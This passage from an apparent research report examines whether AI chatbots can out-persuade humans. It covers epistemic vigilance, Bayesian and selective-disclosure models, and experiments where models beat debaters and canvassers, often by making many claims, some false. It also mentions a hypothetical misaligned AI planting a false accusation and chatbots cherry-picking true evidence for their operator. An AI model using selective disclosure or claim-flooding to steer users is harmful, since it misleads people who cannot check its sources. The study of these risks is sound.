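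They divide these into vigilance towards the source and vigilance towards the content. People want to know whether a speaker is competent and means well, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been right before. People also compare a claim with what they already believe. If the two conflict, a listener may reject the claim or revise her belief, depending on how sure she is and how far she trusts the speaker. Even a speaker she doesn't trust can give reasons, which the listener can weigh for herself. This matters for the sameness claim because it makes judging an argument on its merits an ordinary part of conversation, something people did long before anyone taught it.

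Hugo Mercier, one of those colleagues, developed the idea in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He compares human communication to an omnivore's diet. An animal that eats only one plant has little need to examine its food, whereas an omnivore can eat far more things and so has to be more careful about poison. Similarly, humans are open to far more messages than other apes are, and more vigilant about them. Mercier rejects the common view that our ancestors were gullible and sophistication came later. He argues that when people's more sophisticated faculties fail, they fall back on rejecting unfamiliar messages, which makes them stubborn rather than gullible.

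His evidence includes attempts at brainwashing during the Korean War. Chinese captors subjected American prisoners to exhaustion, hunger and repeated lectures, but only about two dozen out of several thousand refused to go home. Election campaigns also appear to change few votes. The political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections, and their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose was zero.

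These results suggest that Armstrong feared the wrong half of his comparison. Keeping somebody awake for twenty days may be a poor way to change her mind. Mercier would expect the quiet, rational talk to work, because he holds that people are open to good arguments as well as wary of bad ones. So an experiment in which an AI changes many minds doesn't refute him. He could reply that the participants had heard better arguments than they were used to and had judged them properly. To count against him, the experiment would have to show that people moved just as readily towards conclusions that the evidence didn't support.

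The campaign experiments are also limited because voters in a general election usually know the candidates' parties, have heard a good deal about both, and get rival messages every day. Kalla and Broockman found more evidence of persuasion in primaries and ballot measures, where party labels help voters less. A conversation with a chatbot about an obscure policy is more like a ballot measure campaign than a general election.

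A deeper objection is that this vigilance evolved to deal with human speakers. For most of history, anyone who could discuss a subject fluently and in detail had probably spent time learning about it, so fluency was a fair sign of competence. A language model is fluent about everything. Human speakers also risk their reputation when they sound confident, because listeners will remember if they were wrong. A chatbot's maker may lose customers over a false answer, but the chatbot has no standing among the user's friends to lose. The argument from evolution shows only that listening to humans must have been beneficial on average over many generations. An evolved tendency can stop being useful when conditions change, as the taste for sugar did for the omnivore in Mercier's comparison once sweets were easy to get, so we can't infer that listening to a new kind of speaker will be beneficial too.

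Mercier partly answers this by pointing out that people are bad at reading lies in a speaker's face or voice, and rely much more on whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker has been careful. So a listener loses less than one might expect when the speaker has no face. She can still check any text against what she already knows and ask whether the reasons support the claim. People have also learned to discount advertisements, which their distant ancestors never saw. But they learned this by repeatedly finding out that advertisements had misled them, and someone who never discovers that a chatbot's answer was false cannot learn from it in the same way.

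Plausibility is also a weaker filter than it first appears. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* concedes that AI probably won't be able to convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, but doubts that it would need to. In its example of the politician and her longtime adviser, the accusation contradicts nothing she knows for certain, so comparing it with her existing beliefs won't rule it out. Mercier would presumably reply that people take more care over claims that affect them directly. He notes that workplace rumours tend to be accurate because the people who hear them have a reason to check and colleagues to ask. The politician also has a strong reason to check, and she is safe if she talks to the adviser and others who know him, but much less so if she asks the AI.

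### Predictions that the danger is small

Other sceptics argue from how persuasion has worked in practice rather than from what minds can do. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that three common fears about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) were overblown: that it would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality and personalise it. There is already far more misinformation than anyone reads, and most of its readers belong to a small minority who go looking for it, so consumption is limited by demand, and extra supply changes little. People could already make false stories look convincing, and reliable outlets can use the same tools to improve their own work. On personalisation, the evidence that targeted political messages work much better than general ones was thin, and a campaign still had to get them in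 front of people.

This argument is strong for articles and images that compete for attention, but it applies less well to conversation. Few people go looking for misinformation, but many want advice. When someone asks a chatbot about her mortgage, a persuader using that chatbot doesn't have to find a way to reach her, and she has also revealed a good deal about herself. But she wants a correct answer, and a company that often gave her wrong ones would risk losing her as a customer if she noticed.

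Narayanan and Kapoor make a narrower prediction, which covers only persuading people to act "against their own self-interest". They make the same prediction about forecasting events such as elections, and they think AI is especially unlikely to beat trained humans who work in teams and have simple automated tools.

Their reason is that few real tasks resemble chess, in which human limitations left machines a lot of room to improve. In forecasting, much of the error comes from the world's unpredictability, and no amount of intelligence can remove it. If persuasion is similar, the limit lies in the listener, and Häggström's comparison with Carlsen is misleading, because nobody can force a listener to agree the way a grandmaster can force a win from a good position.

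"Against their own self-interest" is ambiguous, though. If it means against their interest as they see it, the prediction is plausible but leaves out most manipulation. Victims of investment fraud, for example, hand over their savings because they expect to get rich. If it means against their actual interest, the prediction covers fraud but is a much stronger claim. Human fraudsters already persuade people to do ruinous things, so the question is whether an AI could succeed more often, or with people a human fraudster couldn't fool. Even if it couldn't, an AI that matched a good fraudster could work on many more victims at once, which would be enough to refute the sufficiency claim by the standard set out earlier.

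Mercier's theory supports the idea of a ceiling on persuasion less than his scepticism might suggest. If listeners resist weak arguments and accept strong ones, persuaders are limited by how many strong arguments they have, and a system that has read almost everything may have far more than any canvasser. That is no problem when the system argues for a true conclusion, but it can also argue for a false one by looking for facts that are true and relevant but all favour one side. A listener who checks each of those facts will find nothing wrong.

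## Judging arguments on merit when someone else chose the evidence

To judge an argument on its merit, a listener must check each fact and also decide how much it should change her mind. Most people do the second part by feel, but to give the defence its best chance, we can assume she does it perfectly. The usual standard is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that determines how much a new fact should change someone's confidence in a claim.

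### Bayes' rule in odds

The rule is simplest with odds. Someone who thinks a claim three times as likely to be true as false gives it odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75%. When she learns a new fact, she asks how much more likely that fact would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Statisticians call the answer the likelihood ratio. Then she multiplies:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

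A mother is undecided about whether a tutoring scheme improves children's maths, so her odds are 1 to 1. She reads that results rose at a school that adopted the scheme, and thinks such a report is twice as likely if the scheme works as if it doesn't. Her odds are now 2 to 1, or 67%. A similar report from a second school raises them to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a third school reports no improvement, and that is twice as likely if the scheme doesn't work, her odds fall back to 2 to 1.

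Multiplying the odds works only if the reports are independent. If the second report is a newspaper's account of the first school, it adds almost nothing, and doubling the odds again would count the same fact twice.

### A judge who makes no mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a persuader could still steer a listener who follows this rule without error and knows exactly what the persuader is doing. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is 0.5 or more. The prosecutor can't lie or hide anything, because the law makes him report the full outcome of his investigation. But he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, and what to ask an expert witness.

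If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, since guilt is less likely than innocence. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. He does best with an investigation between these two. It always gives the result "guilty" for guilty defendants, and for innocent defendants it gives "innocent" with probability 4/7 and "guilty" with probability 3/7.

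Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get the result "guilty", and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The other 40 get "innocent". The judge knows that half the people with a "guilty" result are guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. So she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that only 30% are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as he could.

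The judge has reasoned correctly at every step, and 70 of her 100 verdicts are right. But she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation replaced 30 wrongful acquittals with 30 wrongful convictions, so it left her no more accurate.

A cleverer prosecutor couldn't get this judge to convict in more than 60% of cases. Under Bayes' rule, the probabilities of guilt the judge ends up with must average 0.3, the figure she started with. Here she ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases and at 0 in the other 40%. Because she convicts only at 0.5 or above, she can convict in at most 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, no other form of communication would gain a persuader more than this one. That is somewhat reassuring about superintelligence, since the limit doesn't depend on the persuader's intelligence. But it holds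 only for a listener who understands how the persuader produced the evidence.

The formula also suggests a defence against this kind of persuasion, which is to decide in advance how sure one needs to be. If the judge convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, the prosecutor could get at most about 33 of every 100 defendants convicted (0.3 ÷ 0.9), and only about 3 of those 33 would be innocent. The defence works in the same way whoever is persuading.

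In *bayesian persuasion*, an economist's post on LessWrong, Tadepalli connected this model with the dangers of persuasive AI. One doubt raised in the discussion there is whether anyone could define the set of possible states of the world in most real cases. Without that set, an AI's best strategy would be hard to calculate, but the example shows with only two states, guilty and innocent, that perfect reasoning doesn't make a listener immune.

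The bigger difference between the courtroom and a chatbot is the duty to report. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend their assumption by citing *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused. Most persuaders have no such duty, so they can look at all the evidence and pass on only what suits them.

### Six findings out of twenty

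Suppose twenty schools have tried the tutoring scheme, and each result independently shifts the odds that it works by a factor of 2. Six results favour the scheme and fourteen count against it. A mother who starts at even odds and reads all twenty doubles her odds six times and halves them fourteen times. She ends at odds of 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%, and is nearly certain that the scheme doesn't work.

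Now a persuader shows her only the six. All of them are true, and she gives each the weight it deserves. If she assumes they are all the evidence, her odds go from 1 to 1 to 64 to 1, and she is 98.5% sure that the scheme works. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, call this the listener's "naive belief", the one she would hold if she thought the speaker had disclosed everything. Rechecking the six reports would not reveal her mistake, because the mistake is her assumption that there are no others.

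A persuader who can deliver more findings does more damage. Two favourable findings would raise her confidence to 80%, four to 94% and five to 97%. Resolving not to enrol her son until she is 95% sure would protect her from a persuader with four findings but not from one with five. A high threshold therefore helps her less than it helped the judge.

How much true support a persuader can offer for a false claim depends mainly on how much he can read. Suppose a favourable result doubles the odds that a scheme works and an unfavourable one halves them. A scheme that works then produces favourable results two times in three, and a useless one still produces them one time in three, so six favourable results out of twenty is about what a useless scheme would yield. Someone who reads six reports on a useless scheme will find about two he can use to support it, and someone who reads three hundred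 will find about a hundred.

This kind of persuasion can also look fair. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, describes an "objective style" that sets out facts and reasons without spin, and notes that a speaker can use it while presenting a highly selective subset of the facts. Human persuaders can do this without saying anything false, as in his examples of a philosopher who gives a slanted summary of the arguments about his favourite view and a historian who picks the facts that flatter his hero.

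### Assuming the worst about what is missing

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out the classic remedy in 1981. In Grossman's paper, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, a seller offers boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller knows the number in each box. He may keep quiet or be vague, but he may not lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because if it held three apples, he could have said "at least three" and charged more. If he says "at least six", they should conclude that it holds exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven". Once buyers reason this way, the seller gains nothing from being vague and may as well state the number.

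In *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), a salesman has several pieces of data about his product, and he can report or conceal each one but not falsify it. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is as bad for the product as it could be. The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

The remedy works on the tutoring scheme if the mother knows that there were twenty trials. She sees six favourable results, assumes that the other fourteen were unfavourable, and arrives at 0.4%, the same figure she would have reached with the full evidence. If she had seen eleven favourable results, she would have arrived at odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the scheme, or 80%. She doesn't need to know anything about the speaker's psychology, or whether the speaker has one, so this defence supports the sameness claim well.

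People often don't allow enough for withheld evidence, even when the one withholding it is another person. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which participants with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it when it wasn't. Many of the participants on the receiving end weren't sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. A buyer of apples gets that feedback when she opens the box, but a mother who has read six of twenty reports may never come across the other fourteen.

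Partial disclosure doesn't seem to make people more suspicious. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* reports a laboratory test in which senders could disclose one or two attributes. The senders expected that disclosing only one would make receivers more suspicious of the other, but it didn't. In an experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, a "researcher" could manipulate which sample an "evaluator" saw, and always benefited from being able to do so.

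*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the twenty-schools case. Senders in the study tried to influence a receiver with verifiable evidence drawn from a larger pool, and the design separated the effects of selection (choosing which items to show) from those of concealment. The theory's main predictions held, and the results suggest that selection matters more than concealment. If so, a receiver who looks out only for silence would miss much of the problem, because a persuader can select evidence carefully and still present plenty of it.

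### When the listener can't tell how much the speaker knows

Extreme scepticism depends on Milgrom's explicit assumption that the buyer can verify both the product data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know". He noted that one could instead assume that the number of data points varies in a way nobody can check, but left that case to others.

Ronald Dye (1985) and later Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied markets where investors can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or no news. These investors can't treat silence as proof of the worst, so managers with bad news keep quiet and pass for managers who have nothing to report.

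In the tutoring example, suppose the mother sees six favourable findings and knows that the speaker would never show her an unfavourable one. She thinks it equally likely that he looked at six trials or at twenty. If he looked at six, all of them favoured the scheme, and if he looked at twenty, fourteen went against it. Bayes' rule then gives her about 33%, which is the right answer given what she knows. It is far from both the 98.5% she would reach if she knew he had looked at six and the 0.4% she would reach if she knew he had looked at twenty. If she had thought six trials nine times as likely as twenty, she would have ended at 80%.

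Her conclusion now depends heavily on a guess about how much the speaker searched, and studying the six findings more carefully won't improve that guess. Asking him won't help either, because he could say "that's all there is" even if he had looked at twenty trials and reported only six.

Suppose two speakers show her the same six findings. She will be 33% confident in either one's claim, although the full evidence would justify 98.5% for the first speaker, who looked at only six trials, and 0.4% for the second, who looked at twenty. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) proves a more general version for large datasets. Compared with letting the listener see everything, voluntary disclosure hurts speakers who have little data or a good case, because they disclose it all and still meet suspicion. It helps speakers with a lot of data and a poor case, who can leave out what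 doesn't suit them.

Gao's speakers don't necessarily hide all the bad news either. They can trim a dataset until it looks like the complete dataset of someone with a better case. A tutoring scheme that worked would produce about two favourable results for every unfavourable one, so a persuader might show the mother six favourable results and three unfavourable ones. If she thought those nine were all the results, she would reach 8 to 1, or 89%, and might well admire his candour. Many people treat a few admitted drawbacks as a sign of balance. That is perhaps reasonable with a human salesman, who may not have the patience to work out how many drawbacks to admit, but a program can work it out easily.

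Dai and colleagues return to the prosecutor's problem with this uncertainty added. Their persuader runs one test in public, and may then run others in secret and publish only the results he likes. If the listener knows the maximum number of extra tests he could run, he can show that he is hiding nothing by running that many uninformative tests and publishing them all. If she is unsure enough about the number, and he would gain from more good news after the first test, her suspicion leaves him with less influence than if he could commit to stopping. An honest persuader therefore has a reason to want someone to audit his testing.

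Their real examples come from the drug industry. Merck delayed releasing trial data that linked its painkiller Vioxx to heart problems. Legal filings revealed that GSK had concealed clinical trial evidence that its antidepressant Paxil could cause suicidal thoughts in teenagers. The doctors who prescribed these drugs were trained to assess evidence, but they could not assess evidence that the companies withheld.

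A speaker can also pass on a selection of evidence that other people made. In Antić and Pei (2026), *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations*, each person inherits some evidence, adds an observation and decides what to tell the next. The model fits parents who want their children to believe that hard work pays. As it becomes nearly certain that messages get through, people pass on less and less, until only the most favourable kind of evidence survives. This is because listeners can infer from a good story that its teller left out a run of bad ones before it, and the more reliable the chain, the longer that run probably was. Only a very good story is then worth telling. Someone near the end of the chain could therefore say sincerely "I've told you everything I know", and a chatbot that accurately summarised the surviving stories would also pass on the slant.

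### What a tireless searcher changes

Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, ask how a listener can learn anything from a persuader who searches in private. In one example, a girl wants to go to a party. Her parents will allow it only if the place is safe, and she tells them that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. The parents may reasonably suspect that she has asked several other friends and isn't mentioning those who have to stay at home.

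The girl's parents can still learn something by insisting on enough favourable examples. Each enquiry takes her some effort, and if the party is unsafe, most of her friends' parents will have said no, so she would probably get discouraged and stop. If she does come back with the required number, that is itself evidence that the party is safe.

This works only because searching takes effort. In the model, a persuader who has more to gain, or who can search more easily, must produce more arguments to be equally convincing. If the listener can take in only a limited number, persuasion becomes impossible once the persuader's stakes are high enough or searching is easy enough. A chatbot can search with very little effort, and its user has perhaps a quarter of an hour. According to the model, if she also thinks its operator has a lot to gain, she should ignore its arguments altogether. That would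 keep her safe, but she would miss its good arguments too.

Felgenhauer and Schulte conclude that the same evidence can have a different value depending on who presents it. This is compatible with premise (2), that the merit of an argument does not depend on who makes it. "Ann and Susan are allowed to go" is just as true, and just as relevant, whether the girl says it or a neighbour mentions it by chance, but how much the parents should infer from hearing it depends on who says it. The advice people draw from premise (2), to judge the argument and forget about the speaker, is therefore bad whenever the speaker has chosen the evidence.

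The traditional answer to one-sided evidence is to hear the other side. If an opponent shows the mother all fourteen unfavourable results, she has seen all twenty and reaches 0.4% without having to guess how much anyone searched. But the opponent has to search as thoroughly as the persuader. If he is a busy teacher who has found only two of the fourteen, she sees six favourable results and two unfavourable ones. If she assumes those eight are all there are, she reaches odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. She could ask a chatbot to look for results the teacher missed, which would help a great deal if it searched as hard for her as the first chatbot did for its operator. A chatbot that picked findings to please her would again leave her with one-sided evidence, and "Influence that does not arrive as an argument" describes what a flatterer can do even to a perfectly rational learner.

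Weighing each argument fairly protects a listener only if she also has a fair idea of how much evidence the speaker looked through and how much they left out. This was already true of lawyers and drug companies, so the problem isn't unique to AI. But AI can search far more evidence than a human advocate and present more of what it finds. "AI against skilled human persuaders" gives the measured number of claims per conversation.

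A chatbot can draw on far more studies than a person can, so a listener's experience of people is a poor guide to judging its evidence. A canvasser who cites six good findings probably hasn't read hundreds of studies to get them, and a listener who assumes he has read a handful won't go far wrong. If she assumes the same of a chatbot, which may have picked its six from hundreds, she will be much too impressed by them. In both cases she needs to ask how many studies the findings were chosen from, but her experience of people will lead her to underestimate the number for the chatbot.

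## AI against skilled human persuaders

A chatbot can gather more evidence than a canvasser, but this makes it more dangerous only if it also changes more minds. For several years, experiments suggested that chatbots were no more persuasive than people.

In most of the early experiments, people read a short text by a language model or by a person. According to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), Claude 3 Opus, an advanced model of its time, wrote arguments about emerging policy issues that were about as persuasive as human ones. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that tested models directly against human persuaders. On average, the models did better by a negligible 0.02 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures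 how widely people's scores vary). The margin of error ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the difference could easily be zero.

The meta-analysis was published in December 2025, but its search for studies ended that May. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven used a single message that the reader couldn't reply to. The results varied far more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, subject and format together, the models' performance relative to humans was about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in single messages. They warn that 12 comparisons are too few for much confidence in this result.

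Some early evidence put AI well behind humans. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both AI and human callers to chase overdue loans. The lender left very small debts to the AI permanently and passed slightly larger ones to humans within six days. A month after the due date, the AI had collected 9 percentage points less of the overdue money than humans had, and after a year it was still about 5 points behind. In a separate randomised test, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise repayment to the AI than to a human, and they broke more of the promises they made to it.

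The lender's AI followed scripts in an obviously synthetic voice, and the data begin in 2021, so these results are little evidence of how well current models argue. The finding about broken promises may stay relevant for longer. Human persuaders have power partly because people find it awkward to let them down, as the patient did with his disappointed doctor. A chatbot may lack some of that power, however good its arguments are.

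### A quiz with money at stake

In many early comparisons, neither the persuaders nor the people they were trying to persuade had much reason to try hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid quiz takers for correct answers and paid human persuaders when a quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right one or the wrong one. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

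Participants followed Claude 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for the right answer, they followed Claude 88.6% of the time and humans 85.1%. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they followed Claude 45.7% of the time and humans 35.4%.

These results give Mercier's view some support. People followed good advice about twice as often as bad advice, and even Claude usually failed to mislead them. But Claude's lead over human persuaders was about 10 points when it argued for a falsehood and only 3.5 when it argued for the truth. Part of that difference may be because humans arguing for the truth already succeeded 85% of the time, which left little room for improvement. Even so, replacing a human persuader with Claude increased listeners' errors more than it increased their correct answers. The rules also barred quiz takers from searching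 the web, which a careful person would have done first.

Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues link this decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. If they are right, ordinary vigilance also works against AI, provided that people notice its errors.

### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The effects below are in points on a 0 to 100 agreement scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

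GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in a conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. This probably helps explain why the early experiments found so little.

Neither making models larger nor tailoring their arguments to each person made AI much more persuasive, though it is commonly feared that these will make it irresistible. Training a model with ten times as much computation added about 1.6 points. Telling it about the person it was addressing added 0.4 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point.

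The further training that developers give a model after it has learned to predict text had a larger effect. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the persuader drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked the most promising. This resembles the persuader in the LessWrong discussion who tries arguments on a simulated person first, except that the second model predicted the reactions of listeners in general. The method raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, level with a much larger commercial one. Preventing the biggest companies from building persuasive models would therefore not prevent others from building them.

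It is less clear which kind of training helps. Hackenburg's team found that training models to imitate successful conversations did not make them more persuasive. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) that training a small model on persuasive arguments did help. Its texts moved readers 0.30 standard deviations further than those of an earlier version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training to prefer the stronger of two arguments added nothing. The 835 participants read fixed texts instead of conversing with a model, and in that setting GPT-4's texts were no more persuasive than a neutral text.

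Hackenburg's team also compared eight instructions for the persuader. The best, to concentrate on facts and evidence, produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can." Two methods from research on human persuasion, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing involves drawing out the listener's experiences and listening without judging.

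The most persuasive AI relied on information rather than psychological tricks, but many of its facts were wrong. When the later version of GPT-4o was instructed to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instruction would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. This combination made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and nearly 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

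The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to make many claims probably runs short of true ones it can recall correctly. So the errors may be a side effect, and a persuader with better sources could be just as effective without them.

### Debaters, canvassers and a slower machine

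In 2026 a largely overlapping team, Hackenburg and colleagues, ran the contest with debaters and canvassers from the opening section. It consisted of four experiments with 18,978 conversations, and the team registered their plans for each in advance. Three experiments were about British policies and the fourth was about donations to charity. The team used leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, and didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI. The comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

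| Human persuaders | Who they were | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 of the best performers in a tournament of 1,154 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 fundraisers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 semi-finalists or better from major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
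| Coached elite debaters | 43 of the same debaters after eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had the advantage of choosing the policies that everyone would argue about. They also did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000 as well as bonuses for each conversation. Yet none of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. The best of them, a coached debater, fell about 4 points short. Among listeners who began by opposing the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

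During coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written at any point in it. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with more facts, but moved people by only 1 point more than before, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

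Slowing the AI down worked much better. Before coaching, a debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while an AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7. The conversations had as many turns as before, so people leaving early doesn't explain the smaller lead.

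The researchers think the number of claims explains much of AI's lead over humans. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views moved. After allowing for it, the researchers could detect no further advantage for AI. They also tested Liu and colleagues' suggestion that models win by expressing more conviction. AI used fewer emphatic words than humans in the researchers' own conversations, so conviction can't explain its lead there.

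The number of claims does not fully explain these results. Coaching raised the debaters' output by 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, which implies an increase from about three claims to between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many but only tied with them. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, or benefited from something other than the number of claims. The restriction also gave listeners a minute and a half between messages, which they may have used to think of objections.

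Even if the number of claims is what matters, the researchers mention three ways it could work. Each fact might add a little support, as the school reports did for the mother who was considering the tutoring scheme. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing what is on it. The first two are compatible with judging arguments on their merits, though a listener can still go wrong if someone selected the facts. In the third case, the listener is no longer judging the arguments on their merits. The data don't show which of these happened.

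Human persuaders who made more claims also moved people further, and making more claims than a listener has time to answer is an old debating tactic. This fits well with the view that AI manipulation is not a distinct threat. A listener can also remove some of AI's advantage by asking for one claim at a time and taking time over each, as she might with a fast-talking salesman. Judging by the restricted AI, that would reduce AI's effect to about that of a very good human debater, who still moved people by nearly 10 points.

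### Donations

People give up nothing by changing their answer on a scale, but the fourth experiment involved real money. Participants could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. Relative to the comparison group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

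Piling up facts about the cause probably didn't win this contest. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that an AI's effect on what people think is unrelated to its effect on what they do. Telling the AI to provide information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to change behaviour, such as signing a petition. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had the AI describe what a small donation would achieve. Donors also rated the AI higher than the canvassers for helping them plan a donation and getting them to commit step by step. These ratings are weak evidence, because someone who has just given money may praise everything about the person or program that asked for it.

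The sum was also small, and participants had just received it, so the experiment doesn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about people acting against their own interests.

### What listeners failed to notice

When judging the defences, whether people could tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones matters more than how much they changed their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims against web searches and compared the results with what listeners had said about their persuader.

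Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly with the feeling of having learned a lot. Listeners' ratings of whether their partner "lied or made things up" were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

The researchers got these results by comparing conversations, not by assigning false claims to some listeners and true ones to others. A false claim may also be a small slip, such as a figure that is a few years out of date, which would give listeners little reason to suspect a lie. And policies are not simply true or false, so people who moved towards one because of some false claims didn't necessarily end up with a worse opinion. Listeners look better in the quiz, where every question had a right answer.

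Even so, judging an argument on its merits means checking its premises, and these listeners don't seem to have managed that. They had little time to do it. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, including the time the listener spends writing her replies. If she took one minute to look up each claim, she would need more than half an hour. The woman who asks where the figures came from is asking the right question, but she doesn't have time to ask it about every claim.

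A well-informed listener can reject some claims without looking anything up. Yet AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). This suggests that informed people are nearly as exposed as less informed people to whatever AI does better than humans. The figures only compare AI with human persuaders, so they don't show how much knowledge protects people against persuaders in general.

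Listeners judged human and AI persuaders by the same means and missed false claims from both, but they missed more from AI. This counts against the sufficiency claim, whose extra premise was that no AI uses the shared channel much better than the humans whom existing defences already stop. That premise now looks false for text conversations between strangers.

### How long the effect lasts

Much of the change fades. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A follow-up in September 2026 recontacted participants in the debating experiments, most of whom had talked to a persuader about ten months earlier. Among those who replied, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. When participants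 in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

A lasting effect, even a small one, suggests that participants weren't merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. Ordinary life seems to undo most of a chatbot's influence over time, which helps people whose opinions matter mainly over the long run but not those who have already voted, signed a contract or paid.

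### Speech, repetition and ordinary use

The human persuaders in these experiments typed messages to strangers who were paid to take part. Friends, doctors and politicians have a standing with their listeners that a stranger in a chat window lacks. Speech might also help humans, because it limits how fast an AI can deliver its arguments and because a voice conveys warmth. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies that found only small gains from video over text, and none from adding skilled listening to a video conversation. But no one appears to have tested leading models against skilled humans in speech.

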